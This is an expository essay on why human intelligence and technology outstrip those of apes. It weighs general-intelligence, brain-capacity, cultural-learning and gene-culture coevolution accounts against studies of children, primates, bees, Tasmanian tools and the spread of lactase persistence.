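People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests involve vocabulary, arithmetic or rotating shapes in the mind. Statisticians can summarise this pattern with a single factor called g, which typically accounts for about 40 percent of the differences in people's scores. Burkart and colleagues call the pattern one of the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences, and an analysis of more than 460 data sets supports it. Working memory, the ability to hold several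 things in mind and use them, correlates with g at 0.72 on average.

A single factor need not come from a single ability. Suppose doctors tested the hearts, lungs and kidneys of a large population whose nutrition varied. Nutrition affects all three organs, so people with good hearts would tend to have good lungs, and a common factor would appear even though each organ has its own job. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that g could also arise if separate mental abilities help one another develop during childhood. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects more broadly that g is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of the mind. It measures how people differ, whereas Wallace's puzzle is about an ability that humans have and apes lack.

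Evidence of a similar factor in other animals would at least suggest that general ability is older than human culture. The evidence is strongest in mice, where one factor usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation across tasks such as running mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid unpleasant things. This factor also predicts how efficiently a mouse searches a complex maze. Results for apes conflict. One team gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no general factor in either group. Another gave 13 tasks from much the same set to 99 chimpanzees, found a general factor, and estimated that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in it. The first team had sorted its tasks into categories in advance, which can affect the result, and its analysis also missed g in the children, so it is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack g.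 The positive findings also need care, because *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) warns that the usual statistical methods can mislead when researchers misapply them.

Comparisons between species give more support to general ability. Across 62 primate species, one factor explained 65 percent of the variation in measures of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food, and species with larger brains scored higher on it. Yet an animal can be very capable in one area and not in another. New Caledonian crows are known for sophisticated reasoning about tools, but in *New Caledonian Crows Rapidly Solve a Collaborative Problem without Cooperative Cognition*, they did not understand that another crow could serve as a tool, and they did not keep track of unequal rewards.

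### A primate brain with more neurons

Neuron counts bear more directly on how humans differ from apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way of dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Using such counts, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of cortical neurons to other neurons. It is unusual only in its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans.

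Having many neurons is not enough by itself to produce human-level ability. The African elephant has 257 billion, three times as many as a human, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The rest of the elephant's brain has about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion.

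These counts make it unlikely that humans have a large new organ for reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about wiring, since two circuits with different functions can contain the same number of cells. Some regions may also have grown more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard this growth as continuing a trend that began in an ancestor humans share with other apes.

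### More capacity with the same design

Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that a single inherited change is enough to explain what is distinctive about human thought. The change is quantitative, an increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special adaptation, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds. An adaptation for grammar would not explain toolmaking, and if theorists give every skill its own adaptation, they can explain anything after the fact and predict very little.

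A quantitative difference in memory can produce a qualitative difference in ability, because some patterns don't show up in short sequences. Someone who has seen only AB or ABA has no reason to suspect a repeating pair, which first appears in ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared sequences with the shortest computer program that would produce each one. Up to about four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner would have to memorise it. Beyond that length, there were rules to discover. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms, and nobody can grasp it while holding only three of them in mind.

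Species differ greatly in how fast they learn, even on tasks that none of their ancestors faced. In one such task, the subject has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while children aged three to five took 203 on average and six-year-olds took 96. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a mechanism specialised for this task. However, the children had already had years of conversation and teaching, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage.

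Language training points to a similar limit. A bonobo that had learned symbols and spoken English from the age of three months could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse, so it had some grasp of word order. It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has more parts to remember. Over nine months its utterances stayed at little more than one unit of meaning each, while those of a child with similar experience grew from about two to more than three.

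The theory has weak points. Chimpanzees with a year's practice could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, so limited storage alone can't explain their difficulty with rules about four items. The timing in children is also uncertain. Cantlon and Piantadosi place the jump to four-item rules between the ages of three and five, but in the developmental scheme they cite, children reach relations among four terms at eleven. They also appeal to a theorem in computer science, which shows that a computer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, known as regular languages, if its memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input. But the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and every brain has a finite memory, so taken literally it would limit both humans and apes to regular languages.

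If human ability depends on capacity, it should transfer broadly, because a brain that can combine enough items can learn rules about orbits as well as rules about kinship. The ability to learn a given kind of rule should also appear suddenly, when capacity passes the level that kind of rule requires. But achievements might follow much later. Humans had brains of roughly the present size for more than 100,000 years before anyone travelled to space.

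### Old circuits and learned ways of thinking

Reading is a specialised skill, but it cannot have its own evolved module, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people couldn't read. Yet written words activate much the same patch of visual cortex, on the left side of the brain, in skilled readers of very different scripts. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this by neuronal recycling, in which learning gives a new use to a circuit that evolved for something similar. In people who have not learned to read, this patch responds to objects and faces. Dehaene gives a similar account of arithmetic, which draws on a region further up the brain that deals with rough quantities. Monkeys have cells in a comparable region that respond to the number of dots in a picture.

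A recycled brain circuit keeps traces of its older function. A tiger seen from the left is as dangerous as one seen from the right, so the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing. Dehaene thinks this is why children learning to read so often confuse b and d. If people acquire new skills by recycling circuits, they should be able to learn a skill when an existing circuit can be adapted to it, and their mistakes should reflect what that circuit did before. Mathematics and diagrams helped astronauts because they put orbits into a form that circuits for space and quantity could handle. Reuse may be common well beyond humans, since Burkart and colleagues report that nervous systems, including those of invertebrates, seem to gain new functions mostly by reusing existing tissue.

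The psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends the example of reading to thought in general. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that people learn from others how to think as well as what to think. In this view, imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking are "gadgets" that each child builds through contact with other people, as a pupil learns to read. Heyes thinks genes make a modest initial contribution, including a friendlier temperament, more attention to other people, and stronger general-purpose learning and memory. In a simple parallel, chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

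Transfer would then depend heavily on what a person had learned. A rocket engineer can solve unfamiliar problems because teachers passed on algebra, proof and the habit of checking results. Someone with an equally good brain but no such training would have far fewer ways to start. The effects of learning are hard to separate from those of capacity, as the development of mind reading shows. Young children usually fail to predict that a person with a false belief will act on it, and start to succeed at around five. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study in which the ability to handle several relations at once explained 80 percent of the age-related differences on this task among children aged three to five. But children also gain two years of conversation between those ages, so learning may account for some of the improvement.

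### Findings that separate the views

Both the common factor in test scores and people's effortless detection of cheaters are compatible with every view. The gap between children and apes on puzzles with arbitrary wooden objects, however, counts against the view that the mind consists only of evolved modules, because no module would have evolved to solve those puzzles. The brain region specialised for reading develops through learning, so finding a specialised region does not establish that it evolved for its present use.

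The study of chimpanzees and young children is harder to explain with a pure capacity theory. The two groups did equally well on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but the children did better on social tasks. A general advantage should have appeared in both kinds of task. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that learning by watching demands more capacity because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. But the difference could also come from an inherited social bias or from the children's two years among adults who talk to them.

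Heyes's account faces the opposite difficulty, because other primates do not reach a human child's level even when people give them unusually rich social experience, so something in the learner must differ. Heyes's starter kit allows for such a difference, and the more powerful its learning and memory turn out to be, the closer the account comes to Cantlon and Piantadosi's. In another experiment, researchers taught sequences of symbols to Indigenous Amazonian adults, American adults and children, and macaques. The training sequences fitted both a simple order and a nested structure, like brackets within brackets. All the human groups tended to apply the nested structure to new symbols, while the macaques did so only after extra training. American schooling is unlikely to have produced this tendency, but all the people had grown up with language, which is full of nested structure.

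None of these theories implies that an untaught person could work out how to reach the Moon. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) goes further and attributes human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities rather than to innate brainpower. But apes that grow up among people have access to much of the same information and can use very little of it.

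## How accumulated culture made humans powerful

Human children learn far more from others than apes do. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that this is the main reason humans came to live almost everywhere on land. They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they think no one is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the places where foragers live. Through what researchers call cumulative culture, each generation learns what earlier ones knew, adds a little and passes it on, which over time produces tools and practices that no individual could have invented.

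Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who traditionally spent the winter on sea ice at average temperatures of −25 to −35 °C. Women sewed parkas from caribou skins that hunters had taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and edged the hoods with wolverine fur, because frost comes off it easily. There were no trees for fuel, so families heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. The only materials for bows were driftwood, horn and antler, which withstand squeezing better than stretching, so bow makers lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches.

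In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. No British polar expedition had been better equipped, yet every man died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and brought his crew safely through the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues treat such cases as natural experiments, but lack of local knowledge was not the Franklin expedition's only disadvantage. It had more than a hundred men to feed in country where the Inuit lived in small groups, and lead from tinned food may have weakened the crew.

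### Copying the successful

Copying saves effort, but evolutionary models show that this alone would not make a population any better adapted. In a group of foragers who each work out for themselves which plants are safe, a few who copy the others get the same knowledge without the work. They have more surviving children, so copying spreads. More people then copy other copiers, and their information comes from someone who worked it out long ago or in another place. It is often wrong when conditions differ. Copying stops spreading once the harm from these errors cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and by then the population does no better on average than it did when nobody copied.

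Boyd and colleagues describe several ways copying can achieve more than this. People can trust their own experience when it gives a clear answer and copy others when it doesn't. They can also start from a design that already works. About half of very small random changes to an imperfect bow will improve it, while large random changes rarely do, so it is easier to adjust a decent bow than to invent one. And people can copy whoever gets the best results. Someone whose uncle's bow shoots further may copy its thickness, its taper and the plaiting of its sinew. If only the plaiting matters, copying the other two features does little harm. Someone who takes the shape from one expert and the plaiting from another may make a better bow than either expert's, although nobody understands why it is better.

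The keel of the West Greenland kayak came about partly by accident. When hunters there first got guns, they found that a kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied the idea, but their versions were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates turned out to steady the boat there, and fifty years of small improvements led to the modern form.

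### Whether understanding came first

Pinker's armadillo hunters found their prey by reasoning, and Pinker thinks the same ability to reason about causes produced human technology in general. On this view, language and imitation matter because they let people share discoveries with little effort. If this is right, people should usually understand why their tools and customs work, but Boyd and colleagues expect that they often won't.

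A useful custom can persist even when the people who follow it don't understand why it works. Women in Fijian villages avoid certain sea creatures during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and the taboos cover species whose toxins are especially dangerous at those times. The women agree on the taboos but give different reasons for them. In the Americas, cooks put chilli peppers in meat dishes long before anyone knew about microbes, which probably protected people from food poisoning. These cases don't show how the customs began. Someone may once have noticed that women fell ill after eating a particular fish.

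In a 2019 laboratory experiment by a team that included Boyd, students in France tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their results. The final wheels took about 29 seconds on average for the first students in the chains and about 25 for the fifth. The best possible time was about 23 seconds. The students also took a test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

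In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as the others. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where the centre of mass lies. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about only one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it, and they ended up understanding the other factor less well than students who had inherited no theory.

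Copying can therefore improve a simple device without improving people's understanding of it. But the students tended to put the centre of mass in roughly the right area from the start, and the experimenters believe these hunches sped up progress. The students also got an exact score for each wheel, whereas a hunter can't easily tell whether he killed a caribou because of a better arrow or good luck. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

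Spaceflight needed explicit theory. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation relating a rocket's speed to its fuel, decades before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. But he had inherited the mathematics he used, including the calculus that Newton and Leibniz had developed more than two centuries earlier.

### From the first *Homo sapiens* to the Moon

The dates in the table make it hard to explain human power by changes in the brain alone. The table uses 25-year generations, and the dates before farming are approximate.

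| Years ago | Event | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 12,000 |
| 70,000 | People in Africa behave in recognisably modern ways | 2,800 |
| 60,000–50,000 | People spread from Africa into southwest Asia | 2,400–2,000 |
| 45,000 | People reach Australia | 1,800 |
| 30,000 | People reach the Arctic Ocean | 1,200 |
| 12,000 | Farming begins | 480 |
| 5,000 | People live in almost every habitat on land | 200 |
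| 250 | Industrial Revolution begins | 10 |
| 57 | Astronauts land on the Moon | 2 |

Farming, industry and spaceflight all fall within the last 4 percent of the species' history. Natural selection continued during that time, but a major redesign of the brain is unlikely in some 480 generations, and practically impossible in the eight or so between the first factories and the Moon landing. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and of Europeans separated long before farming and spent tens of thousands of years apart, yet descendants of both groups learn to read, write software and fly aircraft. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had brains capable of learning these skills.

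Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with no cultural learning. A modern brain may have been necessary for the technology that came later, but it can't explain why people took so long to start farming and then went from farms to rockets so quickly. A growing stock of knowledge, in which each addition makes others possible, explains this timing much better.

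### Apes, monkeys and small children

If culture matters this much, children should differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) found that chimpanzees matched young children on physical problems but not on social ones. They chose children aged two and a half, who were too young for school to have affected them, and also tested 32 orangutans. In the physical tests, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as its container moved, compare quantities or choose a suitable tool. In the social tests, they had to use someone's gestures to find a reward, follow a gaze, or solve a problem after watching a person solve it.

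Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59 percent. On the social trials, children got 74 percent right, and the two ape species got between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children gain most other distinctively human abilities through these skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of them.

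The children had the advantages of two years among adults who talked to them and an experimenter of their own species. The physical tests may also have been too easy to reveal a difference in general ability. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and found their results largely comparable to those of apes.

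In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested whether skills would build on one another. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door uncovered a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

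In 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage and four others reached the second. Adding a trained demonstrator to other chimpanzee groups made little difference. In 53 hours, two capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third. In only two and a half hours, 15 of 35 three- and four-year-old children reached the third stage. The children taught one another 23 times, with remarks like "push that button there", and gave away rewards 215 times. No animal was seen to do either. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had been given rewards, or had mostly copied others. Of the eight children who solved nothing, seven had not been taught or given rewards and had not mostly copied others.

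Dean and colleagues took this as strong support for the idea that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity, but they had not tested children alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a follow-up that Dean co-wrote, children reached the third stage without any social support. Help from others may have made success quicker or more common, but a single child could find the solution, so it is not an example of something only a culture could produce. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also questioned whether children would have been so easy-going if the prizes had been sweets.

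### Population size and lost skills

A copy is usually a little worse than the original, so one might expect skills to decay over time. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when a population can avoid this. In Henrich's model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average skill of the population changes in each generation by

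Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z̄ is the average skill and Δz̄ is the change in it. The number of people who learn from one another is N, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The term α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. The term β measures how much the copies vary. Henrich assumes that the results of copying follow a lopsided curve called a Gumbel distribution, which gives the rest of the formula. With this curve, the best of N people is expected to be β ln N above the average, and a few lucky copies pull the average copy 0.577β above the typical one. Average skill improves if these two gains together exceed α.

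Suppose that carving barbed bone points has an α of 8 and a β of 1. (These values are only for illustration.) In a pool of 4,000 learners, ln N is 8.29, and the change in each generation is

−8 + 0.577 + 8.29 = +0.87

If rising seas cut the pool to 1,000, ln N falls to 6.91, and the change becomes

−8 + 0.577 + 6.91 = −0.51

The average carver's skill now falls with each generation. The pool would need about 1,700 people to keep the skill steady. An easier skill with an α of 5 would need only about 80, so it would keep improving after the split. Because the effect of population is logarithmic, each doubling of the pool adds only 0.69β, so changes in population matter most for skills already close to the point of decline.

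Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while difficult ones decay. Henrich puts the pool of learners at 800 to 1,000, based on an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants.

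Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, and grease and ochre may have kept people warmer than clothes. Another proposal is that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals, so Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and has similar vegetation and cold winds, hunted seals as the Tasmanians did but also fished, sewed skins and used bows and bone-tipped arrows. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and traded ideas with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the explanations based on climate, but it can't isolate the effect of population because the two places have different histories.

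The wider debate also continues. Critics argue that population size fails to explain past changes in cultural complexity, and that too many writers treat Henrich's hypothesis as established. Defenders reply that the critics overlook findings that link population size to rates of innovation and to the complexity of languages. Nobody knows the equation's real α and β for bone points or fishing nets, so it is always possible to choose values that fit a loss after the fact. The equation also assumes that everyone can identify and copy the best person in the pool. If learners only ever see ten people at work, the effective N is closer to ten, however many people live on the island.

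The loss of skills among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is better documented. Boyd and colleagues recount that an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but could not make them. They went without these tools for some forty years, and their numbers fell, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, so they clearly had a use for them. This is strong evidence that a small group can lose knowledge it needs and fail to reinvent it. But the sudden death of experts is a different process from the gradual decay in Henrich's equation.

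Laboratory studies come closer to testing the equation's mechanism. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger groups, in partly connected groups, and in groups whose members can teach or talk to one another. These results make it plausible that group size affected early technology, but they can't show how large the effect was over thousands of years.

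### What animals pass on

Animals have traditions too. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* cites archaeological evidence that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years and capuchins for more than 3,000. When people moved bighorn sheep to new ranges, the sheep did not migrate at first, but over generations the herds migrated further and got better at following fresh grass up the mountains.

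Two experiments from March 2024 suggest that animals can pass on skills they would not have worked out alone, which many researchers had doubted. In one, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*) gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a machine that dispensed peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop in the ball and push the drawer shut. None managed this in three months, although many tried. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next 39 sessions, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching at least nine successes. Another watched more than 400 successes without learning it.

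In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a box of sugar solution. A bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one, and only the red tab led to sugar. Colonies with no trained bee never opened the box, even with access for three hours a day over 24 days. Of the 15 untrained bees that each foraged alongside a trained one, five learned to open it.

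An animal might eventually have found either solution if given longer than three months or 24 days. Thieves also took many of the recordings from the chimpanzees' first three months, so the claim that none succeeded rests partly on what the researchers remember seeing. Even so, the results make it unlikely that humans are the only species able to learn from others what they can't readily discover themselves. The results do not show that chimpanzees or bees build up technology, because in both cases people designed the solution and trained the first animal to use it. The bees would not push the blue tab in training until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Demonstrations also don't always work. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, four chimpanzees failed to learn from human demonstrators how to make and use sharp stone tools.

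Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and grow more complex over time. They propose that human culture is special because it has no evident limit to what it can come to include. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan connects this open-endedness to the ability to think in long sequences of steps with goals inside other goals. A rocket engineer, for example, works on a valve to build a pump, on the pump to build an engine, and on the engine to make a journey possible.

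Open-endedness describes the difference between whale song and engineering better than accumulation does, but it is an incomplete explanation until someone identifies the ability that makes it possible. If that ability is holding long nested plans in mind, Morgan and Feldman's proposal is close to Cantlon and Piantadosi's idea that human brains simply have more capacity. Better copying would then be only part of what separates people from apes.

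### What started the rise

Few researchers doubt that people depend on inherited knowledge, but explaining why knowledge began to accumulate in one lineage of apes is much harder.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on tools it learned to use from others. In this account, growing dependence on culture then changed human biology, for instance by lengthening childhood. Useful knowledge favours individuals who learn well, and better learners preserve more knowledge. After many thousands of generations of this, comparing living humans with living chimpanzees can't show whether culture or the traits that support it came first, because a trait that now makes culture possible may have evolved as a result of it.

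Cumulative culture may also have had to pass a threshold before it took off. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament between learning strategies. Strategies that tried to refine existing behaviour generally did badly when others had not yet refined much. When highly refined behaviours were already available, even blind copying could succeed. If early human groups faced similar incentives, accumulation would have been hard to start and hard to stop once it had started. But a tournament can only make such a threshold plausible, and it can't show when humans might have crossed it.

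Pope's explanation, that what people learned was no longer lost with each generation, fits the speed of recent history. But it can't be complete, because chimpanzees have passed down nut-cracking for thousands of years without building much on it. Something else had to let each discovery lead to the next. Longer plans, language, better teaching and larger networks of people are all candidates, and they could easily have reinforced one another, but there isn't yet enough evidence to rank them.

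## Why genetic evolution fell behind cultural change

People can learn a useful invention from anyone, so it can reach most people within a few decades, while a useful gene can reach only the descendants of those who carry it. As a result, when new knowledge changes how people live, their drives can stay much the same for a very long time, even if different drives would now lead to more descendants.

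### How long a gene takes to spread

The simplest model gives each organism one copy of each gene, although humans have two. Suppose that carriers of a new variant have 5 percent more offspring than everyone else. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. In this model, which LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives in full, the odds grow by a factor of 1.05 in every generation. For the variant to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, the odds have to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

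ln 9,801 / ln 1.05 = 9.19 / 0.0488 ≈ 188

or about 4,700 years at 25 years per generation. In the ten generations since the Industrial Revolution began, the variant would have gone from 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

Pew Research Center surveys found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 81 percent in 2019. The variant in this example would need about 42 generations, or more than 1,000 years, to make the same gain. It could spread only through differences in how many children people had, whereas people of any age could buy a phone.

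Selection can be very quick in other organisms. In an example from LibreTexts, researchers gave a drug to a macaque infected with a virus related to HIV, and a mutation that made the virus resistant went from undetectable to universal in about seven weeks. The virus reproduces roughly once a day, and the drug gave resistant copies an enormous advantage. Human generations are thousands of times longer, and few human gene variants give nearly as large an advantage.

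### Comparing rates of change

Cultural change isn't always faster than biological evolution. Japanese swordsmiths followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the finches of the Galápagos change measurably from year to year. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) tested which is typically faster by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of spear points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals.

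Cultural and biological change both look faster over short periods, because increases and decreases partly cancel out over long ones. Perreault therefore compared them over equal lengths of time. Over a month, artefacts and animals both typically change in size by about 1 percent. Over a year, artefacts change about 1.5 times as fast as animals. Over 1,000 years, they change 5.7 times as fast, with a typical change of 42 percent for artefacts and 6 percent for animals. Many of the animals have much shorter generations than humans do, and when Perreault measured change per generation instead, artefacts changed faster over every length of time.

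A factor of six is far smaller than the smartphone example suggests, and it is probably an underestimate. Archaeologists often can't tell a rapid change of style from the arrival of a new people, so the fastest cultural changes tend to be missing from the data. The comparison also covers only the sizes of objects. Perreault leaves open whether norms and institutions change at similar rates, and norms about marriage and family size affect fitness more than the thickness of pots does.

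### How genes responded to farming

Genes do respond to cultural change, and the best-known example is the ability of some adults to digest milk. Most mammals largely stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Many Europeans produce it all their lives because of a single mutation, and other mutations with the same effect arose separately in Africa and the Middle East. In this process, which biologists call gene-culture coevolution, a custom such as dairying changes which genes are useful, and the genes that spread may in turn affect the custom.

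The mutation for lifelong lactase production became common in Europe thousands of years after people there began using milk. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) uses nearly 7,000 fat residues from ancient pottery to show that milk was widely used from the beginning of European farming. The earliest known carrier of the mutation lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the mutation remained rare until about 2000 BC. By AD 1200, according to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, 72 percent of people in Germany produced lactase throughout their lives, close to today's figure.

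Estimates of the mutation's advantage range from 1.1 to 19 percent per generation. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* estimates 2.5 percent for Finns, where an earlier study had found 9 to 19 percent. The pottery study estimates 1.1 to 1.7 percent across Europe and nearby parts of Asia.

The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. In a large sample of British adults, 92 percent of those without the mutation mainly use ordinary cow's milk, and the mutation has no meaningful effect on how many children people have. The researchers suggest that milk was dangerous for people without the mutation mainly during famines and outbreaks of disease, when diarrhoea could kill. In China, where the trait is rare, milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades, so a custom can evidently spread before the genes that suit it become common.

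Lactase is one of hundreds of cases of selection. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues from David Reich's genetics laboratory at Harvard analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 living people. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common over time, by more than migration and chance would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, while no earlier study had found more than 21.

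The median advantage at these places was 0.86 percent per generation. In the simple model, a variant with that advantage would need nearly 27,000 years to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. In the 480 generations since farming began, it would have reached about 38 percent. The median includes only places where selection was strong enough to detect, and weaker selection probably affected thousands of others.

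Selection often changed direction before a variant had finished spreading. One variant, which makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent today. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the diseases people faced may have changed.

The strongest signs of selection involve blood and immunity. Selection on variants related to the mind seems to have consisted of many tiny shifts, which are harder to interpret. For example, combinations of variants that are associated today with more years of schooling became more common, mostly before 2,000 years ago, but nobody knows what trait selection was favouring in societies without schools. Ancient DNA is therefore good evidence that human bodies kept adjusting to new ways of life, but much weaker evidence about human motives.

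### How culture separates motives from fitness

A long delay in genetic change makes evolutionary mismatch likely, but each suspected case still needs evidence. ProSocial World's *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024) recommends identifying a trait, the environment in which it evolved and the new environment, and then checking that the trait does more harm in the new one. Some aquatic insects, for example, lay their eggs on solar panels because they find ponds by looking for polarised light, which the panels also reflect. When researchers added white borders to the panels, the panels became 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects.

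Writers on mismatch sometimes count harm to well-being as well as harm to fitness. A disease of old age can cause great suffering while barely affecting how many children people have. Such a disease may well be a mismatch in this broader sense, but it is not evidence that human motives have stopped promoting fitness.

Culture can weaken the link between motives and fitness by adding new options. Contraception and artificial sweeteners let people satisfy old desires without the results that made those desires useful to their ancestors. The desires need not change, just as the insects still look for polarised light.

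Culture can also teach people to value new things. A celibate monk was probably born with much the same drives as anyone else. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a learned idea becomes attractive when it predicts something that innate circuits respond to, such as other people's approval. A community that admires celibacy can therefore make it attractive, even though it prevents reproduction.

Ideas can also undergo their own selection. Children get their genes only from their parents, but they learn from teachers, friends and strangers too, so an idea that leads people to have fewer children can still spread if it makes them more influential. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed this argument in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They proposed that people tend to copy prestigious people, including habits that have little to do with their success. Copying the irrelevant details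 of a bow does little harm, but if the most prestigious people got there by studying for many years and putting off having children, their admirers may copy the delay as well.

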